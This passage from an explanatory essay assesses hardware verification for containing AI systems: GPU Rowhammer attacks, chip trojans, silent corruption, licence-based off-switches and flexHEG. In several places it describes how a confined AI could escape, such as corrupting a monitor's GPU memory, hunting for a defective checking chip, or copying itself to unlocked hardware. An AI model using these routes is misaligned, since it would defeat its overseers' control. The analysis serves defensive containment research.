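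Jauch, Wezel and colleagues then used UPEC in 2023 to build a version of BOOM that doesn't leak through discarded instructions, as described in *Secure-by-Construction Design Methodology for CPUs*. They added circuits that track data read during speculation. In each round, UPEC found a leak and the engineers either blocked the responsible instruction from using such data or fixed a fault in the design. After 12 rounds, UPEC found no more leaks. *Unique Program Execution Checking*, a summary by RPTU, the university in Kaiserslautern where much of this work took place, lists 29 instructions that could leak.

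UPEC also found mistakes in the new tracking circuits. It showed that the third version of BOOM had brought back a Meltdown flaw that its developers had fixed in the second, and they confirmed this. Evidently, a proof about one version of a processor gives little assurance about the next.

The final proof consisted of 329 checks, each of which took about two hours and 25 gigabytes of memory. Run one after another, they would take about 27 days, but they can run in parallel. The secure processor took 36 percent longer than the original to run typical programs, or about 5 percent longer if the defence covered only wrong guesses about branches and jumps. The simplest defence, which delays every read until it is certain to be needed, roughly doubled the running time.

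Tan and colleagues object that UPEC requires too much expert work for each new design. They point out that an earlier proof for BOOM depended on a particularly cautious defence, and that its users had to specify what could cause wrong speculation. As a result, it missed leaks that begin with a badly aligned memory address. This criticism applies less to Jauch and colleagues, who used a less cautious defence, considered every reason for discarding an instruction, and themselves found a leak involving badly aligned addresses. But their method still needs engineers who can interpret each counterexample and supply the necessary facts about the design.

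Tan and colleagues propose an alternative that checks leakage contracts with less expert work. A straightforward check needs two copies of the real processor and two simple processors that determine what the contract allows the program to reveal. Tan and colleagues replaced the simple processors with circuits that read the same information from the instructions the real processor completes. After seven days, the straightforward check had not found a proof for even the simplest secure designs, while theirs succeeded.

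However, their largest complete proof is for a toy out-of-order processor that supports four instructions and can work on only four at a time. Realistic processors work on more than 100 at a time, and the proof time grows exponentially with this number. LeaVe failed on the same toy processor, discarding all its guesses and returning "unknown".

| Processor | Result | Solver time | Main simplifications |
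|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Chip, in order | no leak of protected data | 35 minutes to several hours | cache contents left out; correct operating system assumed |
| Ibex, in order | satisfies its contract | about 25 hours | no interrupts, exceptions or privileged instructions |
| Toy processor, out of order | satisfies its contract | 2.5 hours | four instructions, four in progress at once |
| Small BOOM, out of order | several leaks, no proof | last search stopped after 24 hours | 256-byte caches, no virtual memory |
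| Medium BOOM with defences, out of order | no leak through discarded instructions | 329 checks of about 2 hours | large memory blocks left out; power use ignored |

Medium BOOM is the largest of these designs that has a proof. Jauch and colleagues compare its performance to that of the Arm Cortex-A9, a core used in smartphones around 2011. Tan and colleagues suggest that a much smaller version of a processor already has the features that matter for security. That is a good reason to check the small version for leaks, but finding none there doesn't prove that the full-sized processor is safe.

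*Granite* (2026) presents a modular method for proofs about leakage contracts. Verifying a processor's parts separately is probably the only way to handle much larger designs, because a formula that contains two complete copies of the processor grows too quickly.

### Memory bounds in CHERI processors

The memory protection in the first section gives a program a few large regions. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) controls access to memory much more finely. It replaces ordinary pointers, the addresses that programs store and pass around, with capabilities that also contain bounds and permissions. The processor checks these limits every time the program uses a capability to access memory. As on seL4, a program can't forge a capability, but in CHERI the hardware enforces that rule.

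*CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes the two best-known versions of CHERI. Morello is a server-class research chip that Arm developed with the University of Cambridge and SRI International and delivered in 2021. CHERIoT is a Microsoft Research design for small embedded devices, and CHERIoT-Ibex adds it to the Ibex core.

CHERI's central security property is that programs can only reduce their authority. A program with a capability for addresses 0x40 to 0x7F can make one for 0x40 to 0x4F, but not one for 0x40 to 0x80. In 2022, Bauereiss and colleagues proved for Morello's entire instruction set that no sequence of instructions gives a program more authority than it could already reach, until control passes to other software through an exception or an approved entry point. They used Isabelle, as the seL4 team did, and started from Arm's official definition of the instruction set,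 which is about 62,000 lines long.

That is a theorem about the definition, so it would still hold if Arm had built the chip incorrectly. For the smaller design, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) verifies the processor itself, checking that it reads and writes memory exactly as the instruction set prescribes. If a program tried to write outside its bounds, for example, memory would never receive the write.

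Even this proof doesn't cover timing. *VeriCHERI* (2024) applied the two-copy method to CHERIoT-Ibex and found three security bugs, including a possible timing leak similar to Meltdown. The leak broke no rule of the instruction set, so checking the core against those rules could not have revealed it. According to RPTU, a program could use the leak to test particular bits of data outside its own compartment, and a fix is available. The core is small and its designers' main goal was security, which suggests that such leaks are easy to create by accident.

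A constraint on an AI program would need all three kinds of CHERI proof, because each covers a different property. The Morello theorem is about whether the rules are strong enough, the correctness proof shows whether the circuit follows them, and the two-copy check shows whether the circuit reveals anything else. CHERIoT-Ibex has undergone the last two, but the Morello theorem covers a different instruction set.

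### AI accelerators

Large AI models run mostly on GPUs and similar accelerators. There appears to be no published proof that any such chip keeps one program's data from another. A manufacturer could have an unpublished proof, but outsiders could not check it.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) mentions GPUVerify, a tool that checks programs written for GPUs but not the GPUs themselves. The paper called verification of all the hardware that AI uses "currently an ambitious goal". The UPEC researchers have also found data-dependent timing in hardware accelerators, so their method works on more than ordinary processors. But finding a timing flaw in a component is much easier than proving that a whole chip isolates its users.

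GPU isolation currently rests on design and testing. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature, known as MIG, divides a chip into partitions of preset sizes at startup. According to *Guardian* (2024), this isolates each partition's memory and keeps faults in one from affecting the others. Time protection also relies partly on dividing hardware, which works only if the division covers everything that programs share. *Tunnels for Bootlegging* (2023) reported that MIG left one address cache undivided, which two programs in different partitions could use to communicate. *PAGE404* (2026) described a way to break GPU isolation through the hardware that moves pages of memory.

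Cloud companies also have a financial reason to share these chips as much as possible. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review of how companies run language models, concludes that sharing seriously weakens isolation between customers. In some systems, a malicious customer could reconstruct another's private prompts from stored intermediate results. The easiest remedy is to give each AI system its own chips, which removes the other users but leaves the chips connected to the rest of the data centre.

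In some respects an accelerator should be easier to verify than BOOM. The units that multiply matrices usually follow a fixed schedule, without guessing at branches, and a chip contains many identical copies of each. Engineers could verify one copy and reuse the result. It would be harder to verify what the copies share, such as caches, memory controllers and the links between chips. RPTU's researchers found a problem of this kind in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, where an untrusted component could stop the others from working properly.

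Timing leaks may also be easier to prevent in a neural network than in an ordinary program, because the operator's software runs a sequence of matrix multiplications that mostly doesn't depend on the values of the weights and inputs. If an accelerator satisfied a contract under which timing reveals only the instructions and the memory addresses they use, the network could not send a message through the timing of those multiplications, whatever values it computed. It could still affect the timing through the length of its answer or, if it is built from several parts, through which parts it uses. The operator could hide these differences by always running for the maximum time, but this would use more computing time.

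This advantage disappears when an AI system writes code and runs it, as AI agents routinely do. The AI system then chooses the instructions, which usually run on an ordinary out-of-order processor much larger than BOOM. An operator who wanted a proof could use a simple in-order processor instead, but the code would run far more slowly.

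## From a verified design to a manufactured chip

A proof about a processor's circuits usually concerns a register-transfer description or a netlist, which lists the gates and the wires between them. Both treat every signal as 0 or 1, and in both a wire affects only the gates it connects to. In a real chip, voltages vary continuously. Applying the proof to that chip means assuming that the factory built what the layout shows, each gate follows its formula, memory keeps its contents, and nobody interferes with the hardware. The netlist can't confirm these assumptions, because it is the same whether a particular chip is sound or defective.

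### Changes made at the factory

Most chip designers send their layouts to another company for manufacture. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) investigated what a dishonest factory could add to a layout that was correct in every digital detail. They added a tiny circuit to the OR1200, an open-source processor. The circuit collects a little electric charge each time a certain wire changes value, and the charge leaks away when the wire stops changing. If a program makes the wire change often enough, the charge builds up until the circuit changes the bit that records whether the processor is in privileged mode. The program then has the same powers as the operating system.

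Yang and colleagues had chips made with this change and tested ten of them at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. The attack worked on every chip at every temperature, and none of five ordinary benchmark programs triggered it. The extra circuit covered less than 0.08 percent of the chip, and its power use was far smaller than the normal variation in the processor's power use between instructions.

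Engineers call a hidden malicious change like this a hardware trojan. This one violated the assumption that a manufactured chip contains only the circuits in the verified design. Every proof about the OR1200's Verilog would remain valid, because the added capacitor isn't in the Verilog. On Rocket Chip, a similar trojan could put an AI program into machine mode, where the processor ignores the permission bits of unlocked memory regions. The program would first have to learn the trigger or activate it by chance.

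Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, designed trojans that add no circuitry. Factories set the electrical properties of each region of silicon by adding small amounts of other elements, called dopants. Changing the dopant in a few places can leave a transistor permanently on or off, while every wire stays where the layout puts it. These trojans break the assumption that a transistor with the right shape in the right place works as a transistor.

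The first example was a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator should produce 128-bit numbers that nobody can predict. In the altered version, only 32 bits were unpredictable, so anyone who knew about the change could try all 4.3 billion possibilities. The output still passed every test in a standard suite for random numbers, and the trojan could pass the chip's built-in self-test. In the second example, the altered gates gave the right output for every input, so testing every input would have found nothing wrong, but the power they drew depended on a secret key.

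Becker and colleagues worked with layouts and simulations, not manufactured chips, and noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. The two papers are good evidence that such changes are possible and hard to notice, but not of how common the changes are.

### Looking at the chip

A buyer can grind a chip down layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the layout. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed on a purpose-built chip that an electron microscope can distinguish the dopants. But the inspector has to photograph a deeper layer, which takes up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer. Becker and colleagues had thought that finding changed dopants this way would be impractical in a large design.

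Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes a test of how well such inspection works. The researchers had four chips, with smallest features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. They couldn't alter finished chips, so one of them made 40 small changes to the design files, and the others looked for mismatches between the files and the chips without knowing where the changes were. They found 37 of the changes, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. The method also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

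That is a good result for chips of this size, but factories make leading AI chips with much finer processes. At the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce over 300,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to examine each one. A cleaner laboratory and a better microscope would probably help, as the Bochum researchers suggest.

Imaging destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample. If the factory altered its masks, the stencils from which it prints each layer, every chip has the change and one thorough inspection may find it. If somebody instead slipped altered chips into a shipment, and they made up 1 percent of it, a random sample of n chips would miss them all with a probability of about 0.99^n. For 50 chips that is about 60 percent, and the buyer would have to destroy about 300 chips to reduce it to 5 percent. If only one chip in 10,000 were altered, destroying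 300 would give a 3 percent chance of finding an altered one.

### Memory that changes without a write

A dishonest manufacturer is a problem for anyone who buys chips, but an AI program can't change how a chip was made. Rowhammer is more worrying for containment because, like Spectre and Meltdown, it needs only a program running on the machine.

A computer's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in long rows. If a program reads one row over and over, it can drain charge from the neighboring rows until some of their bits change. The program can do this without writing to those rows, and even if it has no permission to write to them. Proofs like seL4's integrity theorem assume that a memory location keeps its value until something writes to it, and this effect breaks that assumption.

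Researchers had known about Rowhammer on ordinary computers for over a decade before anyone demonstrated it on a separate graphics processor. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped eight bits on one Nvidia A6000, a workstation card, but none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. A single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of each of five image-recognition networks by 56 to 80 percent. One flip could therefore make an AI monitor almost useless if an operator ran it on the same card as the AI system it was watching.

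Other groups soon extended the attack. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that most of the 25 tested cards with GDDR6, the type of memory in the A6000, were vulnerable. The researchers used bit flips to alter the tables that control which memory a GPU program can reach. A program on the GPU could then read and write all of the main processor's memory. Some of these attacks worked only with the IOMMU, the circuit that checks devices' memory accesses, turned off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes another that gained full control of the machine even with the IOMMU on.

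The number of flips also rose sharply. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares results for the A6000, taking the earlier figures from each attack's own paper.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000 |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

GPUThor worked on all four card models in the main test: the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With error correction off, it took about a minute on each to find a useful bit flip and gain extra privileges.

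### What error correction can and can't fix

To counter these attacks, Nvidia had mainly recommended turning on error correction, which stores extra check bits with the data. The usual scheme corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two. A simple code with the same property stores 0 as 0000 and 1 as 1111. One flip might turn 0000 into 0001, which is still closer to 0000 than to 1111, so the decoder restores it. Two flips might produce 0011, which is equally far from both, so the decoder reports an error it can't correct. Three flips might produce 0111, which is closer to 1111, so the decoder "corrects" it to the wrong value and gives no warning.

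Lin and colleagues inferred that Nvidia's cards use one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. They tested GPUThor with error correction enabled on only one card, the A6000, because the provider of the other three didn't let customers enable it. Across four banks of memory, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct and one that it silently "corrected" to a wrong value.

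The silent error let an attacker gain full control of the host computer, even with the IOMMU on. Detected errors were also dangerous because the card let programs run for about 10 milliseconds after finding one, and on a host with the IOMMU off, an attacker could take control in under one millisecond. Even without taking control, an attacker could crash the card about once an hour. Preparing either takeover took about four days, though, and an operator who watched the error counts might notice.

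In August, OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers for research, passed on Nvidia's revised advice that operators should combine error correction with the IOMMU and monitor errors, rather than rely on error correction alone. This advice is awkward for seL4, because none of its verified configurations covers the IOMMU.

These results don't directly apply to the chips that run the largest AI models, which mostly use a type of memory called HBM. GPUThor caused no flips on the HBM cards tested, or on cards with GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 memory. But GPUHammer cites laboratory tests that caused flips in an older generation of HBM after about 20,000 accesses to a row. HBM is therefore not immune in principle, and the GPU attacks may have failed because of the defences around it.

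### A circuit that used more than its wiring

The people who developed these attacks knew a lot about memory chips, but an experiment by Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex suggests that a search can exploit physical effects without such knowledge. He described it in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996).

Thompson used one FPGA, a chip whose circuits a user can rewire by loading a new configuration. He wanted a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. A program generated 50 random configurations for a block of 100 cells and scored each one's output on the chip. It then combined and randomly altered the best ones to make the next 50. After about 5,000 rounds, the circuit distinguished the tones perfectly, although it had no clock and no components designed for measuring time.

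Some cells in Thompson's circuit had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them at a fixed value. They presumably affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also worked less well when he loaded it into another part of the same chip. In a digital design model, a cell with no path to the output can't affect it, and a circuit's position makes no difference. A valid proof from the netlist that those cells were irrelevant would therefore not have held for the physical chip.

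This experiment is weak evidence that a capable AI system could find a physical way out of any computer, although people sometimes cite it for that claim. Thompson's search rewired the circuit, which a program on a finished chip can't do. He had also removed the clock. In an ordinary chip, the clock makes the circuit wait until signals have settled, so small physical effects rarely change the result. The search also tested about 250,000 configurations on the real chip and got a score for each.

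An AI system that never changes the layout still chooses instructions and data, so it influences which wires switch and how often. Rowhammer and the A2 trojan show that this can be enough when the hardware has a suitable weakness. The system may also get feedback. Lin and colleagues could tell when the A6000 had corrected an error because their program took 7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5, and an ordinary user could read the card's count of corrected errors. Hiding such counts and precise clocks from a confined AI system would make a search like Thompson's much harder, while letting the system configure an FPGA or help lay out the chip that will confine its successor would make such a search much easier.

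### Chips that calculate wrongly

Some chips fail without an attacker. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported that a few processor cores per several thousand machines occasionally gave wrong results without any error message. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Dixit and colleagues at Facebook, now Meta, reported finding hundreds of faulty processors after testing hundreds of thousands of machines. These rough figures suggest that on the order of one machine in a thousand is affected.

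One of Meta's processors calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156, although it got similar calculations right. AI chips also make such errors. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta described 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs and attributed six of 419 unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption.

Applying the proof to manufactured chips assumes that every copy computes as the design does, but a defect can make a chip compute differently. The address check from the SMT example could be correct in the design and still accept a forbidden address on one defective chip. If one chip in a thousand is faulty, a fleet of 100,000 has about 100 faulty chips. Very few of those faults would be in the checking circuit, because it is small, but an AI system that could run test programs on many machines could look for one where the check fails.

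The usual defence is redundancy, which means doing a calculation twice and comparing the answers. The two calculations should run on different cores, as one of Google's examples shows. A faulty core encrypted data incorrectly but made a matching mistake when decrypting, so it recovered the original data. Other machines got gibberish when they decrypted the same data. If faults in separate chips were independent, two chips would very rarely both be faulty, and when they were, they would usually make different mistakes.

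Independence is hard to achieve, however. Knight and Leveson tested it for software in 1986 by running 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. Two chips made from the same masks would have the same trojan, so comparing them would not reveal it. Using two designs from two factories should help, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much.

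### Attackers with their hands on the machine

Confidential computing is a set of processor features that protect a customer's data from the owner of the machine. The processor encrypts the data in memory. It also uses a secret key to sign a statement of what software it is running, and the customer can check the statement remotely.

In October 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on these features: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker places a small device between the processor and its memory. The device for Battering RAM cost about $50, and the equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to the newer DDR5.

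TEE.fail extracted signing keys from a current Intel system, which made it possible to pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. The attack could also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs, which relies partly on the processor's signed statement. These were laboratory demonstrations, not surveys of many machines. But the number of machines matters less than usual, because an attacker can use one stolen key to sign many false statements until the manufacturer revokes it.

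The attacks broke the assumption that nobody can interfere with the connection between processor and memory. Intel and AMD had already excluded such physical attacks from their threat models, so a proof under those threat models would still be valid. A confined AI system would need a human accomplice to plug in such a device. The attacks are a bigger problem when the owner of the chips is the adversary. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider AI chips that report on their own use, and conclude that such chips would need protection against attackers as capable as a state.

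One form of protection is tamper response, in which a device erases its keys when its sensors detect someone opening or drilling into it. A security certificate records which laboratory tests the device passed, not the probability that it will withstand a new attack. The sensors also protect only what they surround, so sensors inside a processor's package might not detect a device on the memory connection outside it.

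Physical separation is more effective against an attack by software. If the AI system and its monitor run on different machines, Rowhammer on the AI system's machine can't disturb the monitor's memory, and the two don't share a cache. Some physical effects still cross the gap. In *BitWhisper* (2015), Guri and colleagues sent data as heat between two desktop computers up to 40 centimetres apart, at no more than eight bits an hour. That is 24 bytes a day, compared with about a megabyte through the shared cache in the seL4 example. The method also requires cooperating software on both machines, and moving them further apart would stop it. The network connection that makes the AI system useful can carry data out much faster.

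### Adding up the assumptions

A proof's conclusion can be false of a real device only if at least one assumption is false, provided that the proof itself is correct. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If the assumptions fail with probabilities p1 to pn, then

*P(conclusion fails) ≤ p1 + p2 + … + pn*

If ten assumptions each fail with probability 0.001, the chance that at least one fails is at most 0.01, or 1 percent. This bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 0.996 percent. If all ten always fail together, it is 0.1 percent.

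One weak assumption can account for most of the sum. If nine assumptions each have a 0.1 percent chance of being false and the tenth has a 10 percent chance, the bound is 10.9 percent, and making the other nine certain would reduce it only to 10 percent. The bound also covers only one device. If 1,000 devices each have an independent 1 percent chance of failing, at least one will almost certainly fail, and one failure may be enough to break containment.

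The sum leaves out any assumption that nobody thought of. Before researchers published work on the Rowhammer effect in 2014, few engineers would have listed the assumption that reading one row of memory doesn't change the next.

The larger difficulty is estimating the probabilities. Engineers can measure how often a part fails in ordinary use, but, as with the two detectors in the first section, those measurements are of little use against an adversary. Here the adversary can also choose which assumption to attack, and it will choose the easiest to break. The inequality still holds, but its probabilities must now be those of failure under attack. If the adversary can reliably break one assumption, that term is 1 and the bound is useless, however small the other nine terms are.

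The A6000 results show how quickly such an estimate can change. GPUHammer caused eight flips in four memory banks, which contain about 33.5 million 16-byte blocks. Eight flips make 28 pairs, so if the flips fell at random, the chance that any two landed in the same block was about one in 1.2 million. In 2025, an engineer could reasonably have concluded that error correction would deal with the attack.

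About a year later, GPUThor caused roughly 57,000 flips in four banks of the same type of card. Those flips form about 1.6 billion pairs, so the same calculation predicts 49 blocks with two flips. Lin and colleagues found 53. The engineer's formula was right both times, but its result depended on the number of flips, and the attackers had found a way to increase that number about 7,000-fold.

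## Two proposals for hardware that limits an AI system

Tegmark and Omohundro hope that proof can replace estimates of this kind. Their goal is provably compliant hardware, meaning physical devices that can be proven to meet a formal specification. Examples include a lock that opens only with the right key, and a GPU that runs a program only if the program comes with a proof that it obeys the GPU's rules.

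The GPU would only have to check the proof, so an untrusted AI system could write both the program and its proof. People would need to trust the rules, the checker and the hardware that runs it. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker with just 300 lines of code for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics.

Such hardware could enforce several kinds of limit:

- *Mortal AI.* The program has an expiry date, and the hardware has a clock and stops running the program after that date.
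- *Geofenced AI.* The hardware finds its location by GPS and works only in permitted places.
- *Throttled AI.* A GPU needs a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. A regulator could issue them to an approved project, and if the tokens expired quickly, it could stop every machine by withholding new ones.

### An argument from physical law

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a superintelligent AI couldn't get around such limits, because it can't do what is provably impossible. They compare the hardware's guarantees to laws of physics, saying that a chip couldn't run a forbidden program, just as our universe couldn't contain a perpetual motion machine.

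The comparison overstates how much a proof about a chip can guarantee, because conservation of energy applies to every machine, however badly built, while the proof applies only if the chip behaves like its design model. Tegmark and Omohundro add that faster-than-light travel would be provably impossible even inside a simulated universe, but that would be true only while the computer running the simulation worked properly. Rowhammer shows that real hardware can break the rules its programs rely on.

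They recognise this gap. Their list of unsolved problems includes bounding the error when engineers treat a physical device as a computation, and proving that a device's sensors would detect every physically possible attack. The second seems extremely ambitious. In 2023, provably compliant hardware was still a research goal, and they show what would follow if somebody achieved it.

Physical law can help enforce one of these limits. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a chip's location this way, with trusted landmarks sending the messages. The test has an advantage over GPS, whose signals an attacker can imitate with a transmitter. But it locates only whatever holds the chip's secret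 key. An owner who extracted the key could put it on a small computer near the landmark and take the chip elsewhere. Even when it works, the test usually shows only which country a chip is in.

### A chip that stops without a licence

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design for a chip much like the throttled GPU. The chip stops by default and needs regular permission to continue, because its owner could block an authority's "off" signal by keeping the chip offline in a shielded room.

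The chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls something the chip needs for its ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data. A licence works as follows:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and the owner sends it to the authority.
2. If the authority approves, it signs the nonce with its private key and returns the result, which is the licence.
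3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit, then adds a set amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops working. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on.

The nonce stops the owner from using an old licence again. Suppose a million chips, each with a thousand blocks, receive two licences per block every day for five years. That makes about 3.65 trillion licences, and the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10^26. (Petrie's figure is ten times higher because of a slip in the multiplication, but it makes no practical difference.)

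A block needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

### What a proof about the licence would show

A natural specification is that the chip does no computing unless it received a valid licence within the last N clock cycles. Suppose a valid licence sets a counter c to N, and c falls by 1 at every other tick until it reaches 0. The block works only while c is above 0. The specification is then:

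*if the block works at tick t, it accepted a valid licence at some tick from t − N to t − 1.*

This is a safety property, but the induction also needs a fact that connects the counter to the licence:

*if c = k and k > 0, the block accepted its last valid licence N − k + 1 ticks ago.*

Just after a licence arrives, c is N and the licence is one tick old, so c plus the licence's age is N + 1. Until c reaches 0, each later tick reduces c by 1 and makes the licence one tick older, so the sum stays the same. The licence is therefore at most N ticks old while c is above 0. For a 90-day licence on a chip with a billion ticks a second, N is about 7.8 × 10^15, but the induction step is the same for any N.

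Petrie's blocks don't meet this specification, because they count operations instead of ticks. An owner could obtain a licence, leave the chip switched on but idle for a year, and then use the whole allowance. For his design, engineers could instead prove:

*operations since power-on ≤ total allowance from valid licences since power-on.*

The allowance left in the counter is the difference between the two sides, so the proof has to show that it never goes below zero. If the circuit subtracted 1 from an allowance of 0, the counter would wrap around to its largest value and the chip could run for a very long time.

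Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that owners could save up computing time in this way, and suggest requiring them to report their usage. A real-time clock would prevent saving up, but it would add to the trusted base, because an owner could extend a licence by slowing the clock.

Both specifications still rely on the assumption that nobody can forge a licence. The proofs also cover only a single block, so somebody must show that the chip can't do useful work through circuits that no block controls. Petrie suggests auditing the layout for this. A program could search the netlist for data paths that avoid every block, but engineers would have to decide which paths count as useful.

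### Thousands of copies of one circuit

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once to defeat a computer system's defenses. Petrie argues that an attacker facing his design would instead have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. His argument is persuasive for attacks such as editing the wiring with a beam of ions, where each block takes separate work. But identical blocks share any mistake in their logic, so one such mistake could unlock the whole chip. A stolen private key would also unlock every block that accepts it.

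Formal verification would therefore be particularly valuable for the block's logic. It should also be feasible, since the published signature circuit that Petrie cites has fewer than 9,000 gates. However, the circuit's arithmetic may need the algebraic methods used to verify multipliers.

Petrie also proposes mixing several designs on one chip, so that a single flaw wouldn't unlock all the blocks. One design uses no cryptography. The block and the authority share 10,000 secret random bits, and each nonce specifies 50 bits whose values the licence must contain. Petrie calculates that after five years of monthly licences, an attacker who had recorded them all would know at most half the bits. The attacker would then have to guess about 25 bits, which would take roughly 2^25 tries, or about a year at one try per second.

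This calculation assumes a nonce of average difficulty, but the attacker may be able to get a new nonce after each failure, perhaps by restarting the chip. Some nonces will require mostly bits the attacker already knows. The attacker has a one-half chance of knowing each required bit and, if not, a one-half chance of guessing it correctly, so the chance of getting each bit right is three-quarters. The chance of getting all 50 right is 0.75^50, or about 1 in 1.8 million. At one try per second, the attack would take about three weeks on average. Storing 20,000 bits would increase this to about 500 years. Since the weakness is in the protocol, a proof that the circuit follows the protocol wouldn't reveal it.

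### From licences to rules

A licence like this only determines whether the chip runs and for how long. Petrie and Aarne describe a device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, that could enforce more detailed rules. A "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip checks how the chip is used, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor also controls an interlock, a component that all data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through.

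The closer the interlock is to the AI chip, the more traffic it can monitor and the faster it must be. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory, but only 128 gigabytes a second with the network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take about 11 percent of the chip's computing power, compared with 0.5 percent for the network traffic. They prefer to put the interlock in the network card, which is also easier to replace.

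One possible rule would limit the total computation used to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Chips constantly exchange results during training, so a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more, bringing the total to 3,000, and sends its result back. If A adds that 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the chips have performed only 3,000 operations.

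Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each chip. A sends "A: 2,000" with its data, and B returns "A: 2,000, B: 1,000". If two logs have different numbers for a chip, the receiver keeps the larger one. A then has the correct total of 3,000. Engineers could try to prove that the total in a chip's log is never less than the number of operations used to produce its data, assuming that each chip counts its own operations correctly and that all data passes through the interlock.

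The owner could still hide the results of one training run in the supposedly new data for another. To prevent this, the device might accept large amounts of outside data only after an auditor has inspected it, or after a delay of about three months. If each run were limited to 10^26 operations, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs, and the delays between them would total more than two years.

The rules must be open to change. A flexHEG would install an update only if enough of the named parties had signed it, for example five out of seven governments. A licence could also specify the oldest version of the rules the device may use, so an owner couldn't ignore updates indefinitely.

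### How much of a flexHEG proof could cover

David Dalrymple, who developed the original flexHEG idea, wanted a tamper-proof device with no software bugs. He also wanted permanent limits on future rules, so that no update could make the device report on its owner. These limits resemble Tegmark and Omohundro's "provable meta-contracts", which govern changes to other rules. But Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that early devices probably couldn't provide such limits. Somebody would have to define formally what counts as reporting back or as a backdoor, and the software enforcing the definition would have to be correct from the start, because nobody could update it.

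The guarantee processor itself is better suited to formal verification. Petrie and Aarne want it to be small, simple and open source, and they note that Nvidia appears to have formally verified security logic on the small control processors in its GPUs. *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023) supports keeping such a component separate. It describes verifying a compact security unit called SE, which its designers could check without modelling the whole processor. By contrast, it calls formal reasoning about Intel's SGX enclaves infeasible, because a proof would have to cover every processor feature that exposes registers.

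Petrie and Aarne warn that some other, complex components of a flexHEG "resist formal verification methods". This worries them because a country subject to the rules might help design the device. That country could propose an enclosure that a certain kind of laser can defeat, or an interlock with a hidden electrical weakness. Their development plan relies mainly on open designs, inspections and attempts to break the device.

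### What an AI system can do with a valid licence

These designs mainly protect against the people who own the chips. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a billion dollars and expert hardware engineers, but he also considers governments. Petrie and Aarne include companies that might cheat if they thought nobody would notice, and compare them to Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped the company cheat on emissions tests.

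A licence can limit how long an AI system runs on a chip, and a flexHEG can limit where it runs and how much computing goes into training it. But while the licence lasts, the system can write a fraudulent email or attack another computer without violating either specification for the lock. It could also copy itself to a chip without a lock, unless another rule stopped it from leaving.

Rules about content would be much harder to enforce. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that searches a program for security flaws. The computation is the same whether the user intends to repair the flaws or exploit them, so the chip can't distinguish the two. An owner could also get around a limit by dividing a large system into several smaller ones that each stay within it and communicate little with each other. Petrie and colleagues expect the divided system to be less capable, so setting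 lower limits might compensate for the division.

### Guillotine's separate cores

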